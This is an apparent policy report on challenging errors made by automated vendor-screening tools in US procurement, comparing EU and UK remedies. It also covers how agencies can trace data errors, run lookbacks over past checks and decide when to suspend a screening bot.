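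A protest also needs more than disagreement with the agency's judgment. In January, GAO rejected a protest from Strategic Resources, a company that thought its bid for an Army order deserved more strengths. Mondaq's *Bid Protest Minute* reports that GAO wrote that "such disagreement, without more" doesn't make an evaluation unreasonable. Penrose should therefore argue that the delivery date is false, which it can prove, rather than that officers take delivery scores too seriously.

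Once a protester has proved an error, the standard for showing prejudice can be fairly generous. National Law Review's *GAO Sustains Protest Challenging Unequal Discussions* describes a competition to supply marble headstones in which the Department of Veterans Affairs gave only the eventual winner an extra round of discussions. The department argued that the losing bidder had already had several chances to cut its price. GAO still found prejudice, even though the loser's final price was about $4 million higher.

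The Air Force accidentally sent one bidder its competitors' total prices, then sent them to all the bidders to even things up. STS cut its price by about $72 million and won. It told the Air Force that it had considered the prices and that their effect was "impossible to quantify." The Air Force concluded that they had done no harm, but GAO found that the record didn't support this, according to National Law Review's *You Can't Fix a Price Leak by Sharing Prices With Everyone*. By the same reasoning, an agency whose evaluators read a false AI summary would struggle to show that it hadn't influenced them.

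But a supplier can make that argument only if it knows the summary exists. GAO expects a protest to contain "credible allegations that are supported by evidence" from the outset, a standard that National Law Review (2026) traces to GAO's 2025 *Warfighter* decision. If a firm only suspects that the agency used AI, GAO may dismiss its protest before the agency has to produce any records. Salient CRGT had to drop its AI allegation, apparently for that reason. TRAX got the AI reports into the record but lost because it couldn't connect them to an error that affected the award.

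A supplier in this position may do better to attack gaps in the agency's explanation, as Eleit did.

### The June 2026 proposal

On June 23, 2026, the FAR Council proposed a rule to make protests to the agency more useful. A protester who asks for a review above the contracting officer would receive a redacted copy of the source selection decision, the document that explains why the agency chose the winner. The protester could then send the reviewer a supplementary statement based on it.

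This would cover purchases that existing rights do not. According to National Law Review, agencies making defence purchases must provide the redacted decision in the debriefing only for awards above $150 million. Small firms and firms new to defence work can request it for awards between $15 million and $150 million. Penrose's $1 million glove order is far below both thresholds. Civilian agencies have no such requirement.

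Law firms describe the proposal differently. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) reports that protesters could get the agency's final technical evaluation as well as the source selection decision. The evaluation would be more revealing, but the provision that National Law Review quotes mentions only the decision. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* describes agencies as "authorized" to release the documents, but that provision requires agencies' procedures to ensure that the protester receives the decision.

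Delay could remove much of the benefit. The agency would have to provide the decision "within a reasonable time", with no fixed number of days. Under the codified FAR, an appeal within the agency doesn't extend GAO's deadline. If the contracting officer rejects Penrose's protest and Penrose appeals to a higher official, its ten days to go to GAO could run out before it receives the document. Penrose would face less risk at an agency that lets the higher official decide the initial protest.

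Firms may also doubt that the agency will change its mind. SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update* notes that contractors hesitate to ask procurement staff to review a decision those staff have just made. FedScoop quotes the Council's aim of "increasing confidence in agency protests", while Inside Government Contracts says it is unclear how much protesters would gain. For a firm harmed by software, the gain depends on whether the decision mentions the tool. But even a document that mentions only "delivery risk" would give Penrose a reason to produce its bill of lading.

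The proposal is part of FAR Case 2026-001, which the Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026) also covers. Comments closed on July 23, and the Council doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. On November 9, Eric Ueland, a deputy director at OMB, said the overhaul as a whole was "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). But the same change already appears in the interim text that agencies have been adopting, so a supplier should check the agency's own version of Part 33 before assuming it has to wait for a final rule.

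### Remedies in the European Union and Britain

European and British rules give suppliers more opportunity to respond before they lose a contract. The table compares the main rights in larger purchases. The British column covers the Procurement Act 2023, which doesn't apply to most Scottish authorities.

| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Written grounds for a nonresponsibility finding; otherwise a debriefing on request | A summary with the award decision | An assessment summary before the award notice |
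| Chance to answer an exclusion ground | Depends on the ground and the officer | A right to show that the firm has reformed | A right to make representations and provide evidence |
| Pause before signature | No general one; a timely protest can halt work | At least 10 days after electronic notice | At least 8 working days after the award notice |

The pause, known as a standstill, gives a losing bidder time to act while the agency can still change its decision. In Britain, a supplier that starts a claim and notifies the agency during the standstill automatically stops the agency from signing the contract. The general limit for a claim is 30 days from when the supplier knew or should have known of the problem, but by then the agency may already have signed with another bidder.

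European law also limits what can count against a firm. A buyer may exclude a supplier for poor past work only if the failings were significant or persistent and led to early termination, damages or a similar penalty. A single late delivery or a yellow rating would not qualify. Buyers can also set minimum standards for finances and technical ability, which may include a score, but they have to announce the standards in advance and keep them proportionate.

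Under EU law, a firm that has done something wrong can still avoid exclusion through "self-cleaning". It has to show that it has paid or agreed to pay for the damage, cooperated with investigators and taken concrete steps to prevent a repeat. A buyer that isn't satisfied must explain why. British buyers likewise have to consider how long ago the problem occurred and what the firm has done since. Under either system, Calder Ridge would have had the right to tell the buyer about its second factory, whereas in the United States it had to rely on an officer asking.

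Self-cleaning does not help a firm that has nothing to reform. Penrose needs to correct a false record, and it should not have to promise better deliveries to overcome a clerk's mistake. An agency's notice should therefore invite the supplier to dispute the facts as well as explain them.

Data protection law fills little of the gap, because the EU and British limits on automated decisions cover sole traders but not companies. If a tool confuses a company director with a sanctioned person of the same name, the director can ask to see their personal data and have it corrected, which may clear the company too. But Penrose's delivery record is information about a company, so nobody there has a personal right to correct it.

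### How much of the scoring method to publish

The best argument for publishing a scoring method is that suppliers can find errors nobody else is looking for. Penrose knows when its gloves arrived, and with the formula it can work out how much a mistake in the delivery record lowered its score. Without the method, a supplier may not know which of its thousands of records are worth checking and has little hope of proving prejudice. SPRS publishes its formula, so at least one large buyer considers this practical.

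Opponents are right to worry about suppliers gaming the tools. In SPRS, a supplier with one late delivery and one on time scores 64.0 for delivery. If it then delivers 18 small, easy orders on time, its score rises to 96.4, although the government has learned little about whether it can handle a big contract. Gaming is a greater danger with tools that screen for collusion, because companies that know the software flags identical prices can vary them by a few dollars at almost no cost.

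How much an agency should publish about a screening tool depends on how easily a supplier can change the data without changing its behaviour. Publishing how a delivery score is calculated carries little risk, because the data come from government records and a supplier has to deliver on time to improve its score. But bidders set their own prices and could adjust them to avoid a collusion detector, so an agency has good reason to keep the detector's exact thresholds secret. It can still publish what kinds of data the detector uses and how often its flags prove correct, and let a firm respond to the evidence before the agency acts on a flag.

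Confidentiality is a strong reason not to publish every firm's scores, but it doesn't justify hiding a firm's score from the firm itself. The $72 million price cut shows how quickly a bidder can use information about its competitors. A public red rating could also lead a supplier's bank to withdraw credit, and so help cause the failure it predicted. But Penrose needs its own records and the rule that turned them into points, and neither contains another firm's confidential information.

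Explaining a result is harder when a supplier is challenging a rival's, because the explanation may reveal the rival's confidential information. In its 2021 *Klaipėdos* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a buyer can't simply cite confidentiality and refuse to explain. The buyer has to weigh the challenger's interests against the rival's, and may be able to give the challenger a neutral summary without the sensitive details. The FAR Council has proposed some protection for companies in the rival's position. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* explains that an agency would have to follow a set procedure before disregarding a company's confidentiality markings, and Hogan Lovells adds that the company would get a chance to justify them in writing.

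Buyers' most immediate objection to supplier challenges is delay. A GAO protest can take 100 days, which is too long for a hospital to wait for gloves. An incumbent supplier may also protest mainly to keep its contract going a little longer. According to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 33 Crosswalk*, the Council's new text for Part 33 aims to discourage abuse by requiring "clear and substantiated allegations", and it warns that protests aren't a way to get explanations. Buyers usually don't lose their funding during a protest, since FAR's *Subpart 33.1* keeps expiring funds available for 100 days after the final ruling on a GAO protest.

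But if protests aren't meant to provide explanations, suppliers need to get them another way, and it costs less to provide them earlier. In the office with 6,400 checks a year and 60 proposed rejections, the agency could send each of those 60 firms the record behind its proposed rejection and allow five working days for a reply. That would delay fewer than 1 percent of the checks by a week. For an urgent order, the officer could shorten the time to a day, which is long enough for Penrose to email a bill of lading.

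## Tracing errors, repairing past decisions and stopping a tool

When Penrose Gloves proves that a clerk wrongly recorded a delivery as late, an official can correct Penrose's score. But the same clerk may have misdated other firms' deliveries without those firms knowing. An agency that learns of one error has to find the cause, identify the other decisions it affected, and decide whether to keep using the tool in the meantime.

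### Finding where the error is

| Where the error is | How to recognise it | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | The database has a false, missing or outdated entry | The office that entered the record corrects it, and tools that copied it search again |
| Identity match | The record is accurate but belongs to another firm | The tool's owner corrects the matching and rechecks the affected vendors |
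| Rule | The tool has the right firm's record but treats it wrongly, for example by flagging an expired exclusion | The owner corrects the rule and reruns past checks |
| Model | A score or summary doesn't follow from the records | The owner replaces the faulty version and rechecks what it produced |
| Reviewer | The tool's report was right, but the officer misread or ignored it | The manager finds out why and checks the officer's other files |

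The saved copy of the record is a good place to start tracing an error. If it matches the database but not the original document, such as Penrose's bill of lading, the source record is wrong. If all three match, the error came later.

An error can have more than one cause. In August 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began suspending Child Benefit for families whose travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that these records included airline bookings that nobody had used. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that HMRC had also stopped checking the records against tax data, which could have shown that claimants were still in Britain.

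HMRC restored the tax check, which fixed the rule but did not correct the travel records, so it also changed what happens after a match. It no longer suspends a claim at the outset based on those two sources alone, and it gives people at least a month to send evidence, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*.

A buyer often can't correct a source record itself. If the hospital agency learns that an exclusion in SAM.gov is false, it can set its own bot to ignore the entry, but every other agency will still see it. *48 C.F.R. § 9.404*, the FAR section on exclusion records, requires each agency to name the people who enter and update its exclusions. Each record also lists a contact and a telephone number, so the hospital agency knows whom to call.

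Even a correct source record doesn't help a buyer who relies on an outdated copy. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of GSA's Controls to Prevent Contracting With Suspended and Debarred Contractors* (2020) found four excluded contractors that a GSA website still listed as clear 14 to 284 days after their exclusions took effect. The website was supposed to update every night. In another case, the Navy bought $10,269 in services from a suspended portable toilet company because GSA's shopping site showed its contract as valid.

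### What audits of the exclusion records found

The fullest recent audit is GAO's *Federal Data* (2026), which tested nine data sources that agencies use to decide who may receive federal money. Three of its comparisons concern the exclusions in SAM.gov:

| What GAO looked for | Result | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Health department exclusions that should also be in SAM | 13,760 of 81,867 not found (17 percent) | A failing data transfer |
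| Treasury sanctions entries that should also be in SAM | 18,634 of 41,437 not found (45 percent) | Alternate names, and missing or wrong countries |
| SAM exclusions without a unique entity identifier | 128,818 of 172,091 (75 percent) | Mostly records that don't need one, such as those for individuals |

The first two rates probably overstate the gaps. GAO accepted only exact matches, so a shortened middle name could make a record look missing. It avoided "fuzzy" matching, which accepts similar names, because it might confuse "Global Tech Industries Inc" with "Global Technologies Inc".

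But most of the missing health exclusions were a real problem. Officials told GAO that transmission faults beginning in 2018 had probably kept more than 10,000 records out of SAM, and that no transferred records had loaded since April 2022. GAO confirmed in April 2026 that SAM held only six health exclusions created after May 9, 2022. Comparing the number of records sent and received each day would have exposed the faults almost at once.

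The hospital agency should be especially concerned because its suppliers are in the health business. A bot that searches only SAM could miss a firm the health department excluded in 2024. The agency should also search the department's list. That list is one of the databases in Do Not Pay, the Treasury service agencies must use to check eligibility before awards and payments.

A high rate of missing data doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. More than 93 percent of the SAM exclusions that GAO tested for addresses had no first address line, but nearly all of these were for individuals, whose addresses GSA collects but doesn't publish. Other records had no address because agencies could upload them in bulk without one, although the manual entry form required it. GSA fixed this for US and Canadian addresses in early 2026. GAO also found that new checks in the databases generally applied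 only to new records, so errors in older records can remain.

Treasury officials told GAO that they lack the authority to impose data standards on the other agencies' databases that Do Not Pay uses. GAO asked Congress to consider giving Treasury that authority.

The inspector general's older audit found a different cause of missing identifiers. It sampled 20 exclusions filed under a category that doesn't require an identifier, and 16 belonged to entities that had one. A search by identifier would have missed those 16. The sample is too small and selective to give a general error rate, but anyone creating a record can still pick the wrong category.

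Do Not Pay also has a useful way to record false matches. In a guide, Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service tells agencies to label a match "Proper—False Positive" if the name matches but the payee is someone else. Unresolved matches stay "Not Adjudicated". If the hospital agency used similar labels, it could count its bot's false alarms without a special study.

A low error rate in a large database can still affect many people. The Social Security Administration says that less than one-third of one percent of the deaths in its records are wrongly reported, according to Federal News Network's *Social Security sets the record straight on its Death Master File* (2025). With about three million deaths a year in the United States, that could mean up to 10,000 errors a year. Do Not Pay uses this file, so a sole trader wrongly listed as dead could have trouble getting paid.

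### A lookback over 500 checks

A lookback is a search for past decisions that a known error may have affected. Suppose the hospital agency installed a new rule set on June 1, and a programming mistake made the bot match vendors by name instead of identifier. The agency found the fault on June 30, after the bot had run 500 checks. In 12 of them, the bot flagged the vendor and the officer found it nonresponsible. The other 488 vendors passed.

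The log should let the agency find and sort these cases:

| Log field | What the agency learns from it |
|---|---|
| Tool version and rule set | Which 500 checks used the faulty rule |
| Vendor's identifier, and the identifier on the record retrieved | Whether the bot fetched another firm's record |
| Search status and retrieval time | Whether the search finished, and which day's data it used |
| Output and officer's decision | Which 12 vendors lost out and which 488 passed |
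| What the officer checked | Whether someone caught the error by hand |
| Purchase number | Whether the agency has awarded the contract and work has begun |

The rule set is a better guide than the dates, because some offices may have received the new version late. The agency then corrects the rule and reruns all 500 checks on the records as they stood in June, to see which decisions were wrong at the time. It also reruns them on current records, because a firm that was eligible in June may not be eligible now.

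June's records may be hard to recover. The bot saved what it retrieved, but it may have retrieved the wrong firm's record. GAO had to rely on SAM's twice-yearly archive files for its audit and warned that they could miss an exclusion that began and ended between two files. About 8 percent of the exclusions also had no start date. GSA publishes an exclusions file every day, so the hospital agency could save each day's copy.

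Suppose the lookback finds these errors:

| Original result | Checks | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 12 | 7 | 5 sound firms rejected |
| Passed | 488 | 485 | 3 excluded firms passed |

If the agency had rechecked only the rejections, it would have missed all three excluded firms, which have no reason to report the mistake. A random check of 50 passes would have had only about a 28 percent chance of including any of the three. The corrected bot can recheck every pass in about 40 hours of computer time, and staff need to read only the results that change. They should still recheck a sample by hand in case the correction is also faulty.

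A lookback can itself produce wrong figures. In January 2026, HMRC reported that it had restored payments in over 70 percent of its initial cases, according to the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In March, HMRC corrected its data after extra quality checks and put the share of incorrect claims at 40 percent, as Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) reports. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't both be right if every restored payment was valid. HMRC may have restored some payments before it finished checking the claims. By April it had confirmed 59 percent of the claims as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's press notice *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. The hospital agency should therefore count reopened cases separately from confirmed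 errors.

### Repairs before award, after award and during the work

What the agency can do for the five rejected firms, and about the three excluded ones, depends on how far each purchase has gone.

| Stage | Sound firm rejected | Excluded firm passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before award | The officer withdraws the finding and considers the offer again | The officer doesn't award the contract unless the agency head authorises it |
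| After award, before work begins | The agency reconsiders the award and may end the new contract, usually at some cost | The agency holds back orders while its lawyers review the award |
| During the work | The agency corrects the firm's record and invites it to compete for later orders | The agency decides whether to replace the supplier, and blocks renewals and new work |

According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's summary of the FAR, agencies may continue contracts that a firm already held when its exclusion began, but they can't add work, use an option or extend the contract unless the agency head gives compelling reasons in writing. This permission doesn't obviously cover a firm that was already excluded when it won the contract, so the lawyers need to see those cases quickly. They may still decide that the hospitals can't do without the gloves until a replacement arrives.

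To repair a wrongful rejection, an agency has to address the lost contract and also withdraw the nonresponsibility finding everywhere it went. The officer may have entered the finding in the integrity records, where other agencies' bots will copy it. The Army also sends each finding to the official who handles debarment. If the agency doesn't withdraw the finding from all of these places, others will rely on a false record.

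The agency should also tell the rejected firms about the error, even if they never complained. Its letter may start GAO's ten-day limit for filing a protest, so it should name the purchase and include the mistaken record. A firm that has lost the contract for good usually can't recover the lost profit, but it can use a written correction to answer questions from its next customer.

### When to suspend the tool

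An agency should decide in advance what would make it suspend a tool, because once an error turns up, a manager with contracts to award will be tempted to call it an isolated case.

The hospital agency could repeat 100 of the bot's checks by hand each month and suspend the bot if it finds four or more errors. If the true error rate is 1 percent, the chance of a suspension in any month is about one in 50. If the rate rose to 5 percent, the chance would be about three in four. A single failed search that the bot reports as clean should be enough to suspend it, since the same fault is probably in other files.

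HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries from August to October 2025 before pausing to deal with problems, according to the NAO's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC's performance measures focused on compliance outcomes, which can look good even while valid claimants go unpaid. For the same reason, a vendor-screening tool needs a limit on how many sound firms it flags, as well as on how many unsound ones it misses.

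Pausing a tool also has drawbacks, because the travel checks did find incorrect claims. The NAO reports estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first enquiries, though HMRC had initially assumed £128 million for the year. HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 under closer control. The hospital agency could restart its bot in a similar way by rerunning its test cases and then using the bot alongside manual checks for a few weeks.

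Someone has to be able to stop the bot the same day. The head of procurement systems can switch it off but may be reluctant to admit that it has failed, so a senior contracting official should have the same power. In the Army, whoever suspends DORA would also have to release officers from the AFARS rule that they "shall use" it.

Suspending the bot won't help if the source record is wrong. An officer who searched SAM.gov by hand would have missed the same health exclusions. In that case, the agency needs another source, and it can leave the bot running for the searches that still work.

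### Whether staff could take over

Reviewing the bot's output on 500 checks takes about 83 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 500 hours to do the checks by hand at an hour each. A month without the bot would therefore need about 417 extra hours, or two to three full-time staff, while other staff are handling the lookback and calls from suppliers. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls during its first rollout, nearly one for each enquiry.

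A big organisation can spread manual checks across many staff. The Army's planning figures for DORA imply up to 750,000 hours of these checks a year. Split among the roughly 8,000 staff who used the bot in 2020, according to Route Fifty, that is about eight hours each per month. This would be inconvenient but manageable if they know how to do the checks.

The IRS would have found it harder to go back to manual checks, because it had already lost many of its contracting specialists when it introduced its bot. Those checks could have taken up to 17,200 hours a year. An agency that adopts a bot because it is short of people may never have had a realistic fallback.

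An agency is less likely to notice that its staff have lost skills than that it has lost staff. New specialists may never have run a full search, and experienced ones may not have noticed that a website has changed or that their accounts have expired. The agency can test for this every quarter by having a few people do a day's checks without the bot, including some files with known problems. If they take three hours per file or miss the problems, the written fallback plan is unrealistic.

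Canada requires some of this planning. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires recovery and continuity plans in case higher-impact systems become unavailable. Departments must also keep every released version of proprietary software, which would let them rerun a faulty version during a lookback. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

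### What auditors can find that a protest can't

Suppose a fault takes two points off the scores of 5,000 vendors and changes the winner in 20 of the 4,000 competitions they enter. Each firm that lost as a result sees a plausible score and has no reason to protest. If one did protest, it would have to show that two points could have changed the result. An auditor with access to the data could recalculate every score and list the 20 competitions.

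The cases in GAO's exclusions audit were almost as thinly spread. GAO found that 2,074 of the 12.8 million contracts and other awards with usable identifiers, or about one in 6,200, involved a recipient that was excluded at the time of a transaction. A specialist who handled 128 awards a year would come across one roughly every 48 years. The 2,074 awards went to 137 entities and totaled $626.2 million.

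Auditors can also look for missing records, which a bidder could hardly know about. A 2024 GAO report found that agencies across the government underreported administrative agreements, in which a firm accepts conditions instead of being excluded. Only 36 of 70 agencies that submitted procurement data in 2023 certified its quality, according to FEDweek's *Much Data on Agency Procurements Missing or Incomplete, GAO Says*.

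Internal auditors can work faster than a national audit office because they can draw a sample within days and already know the staff, but they report to the agency they are examining. An outside office is more independent and can compare agencies, and its findings can bring public pressure. After the National Audit Office published its report in June 2026, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), wrote to a committee of MPs to welcome the report and update them on the exercise.

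National audits are slow and seldom settle individual cases. GAO worked on its exclusions audit for more than two years, and the National Audit Office did not examine individual benefit claims. GAO did not decide whether any of the 2,074 awards was improper, and some may have been lawful payments on contracts that predated the exclusion. The awarding agencies would have to check each one, preferably starting with contracts still running.
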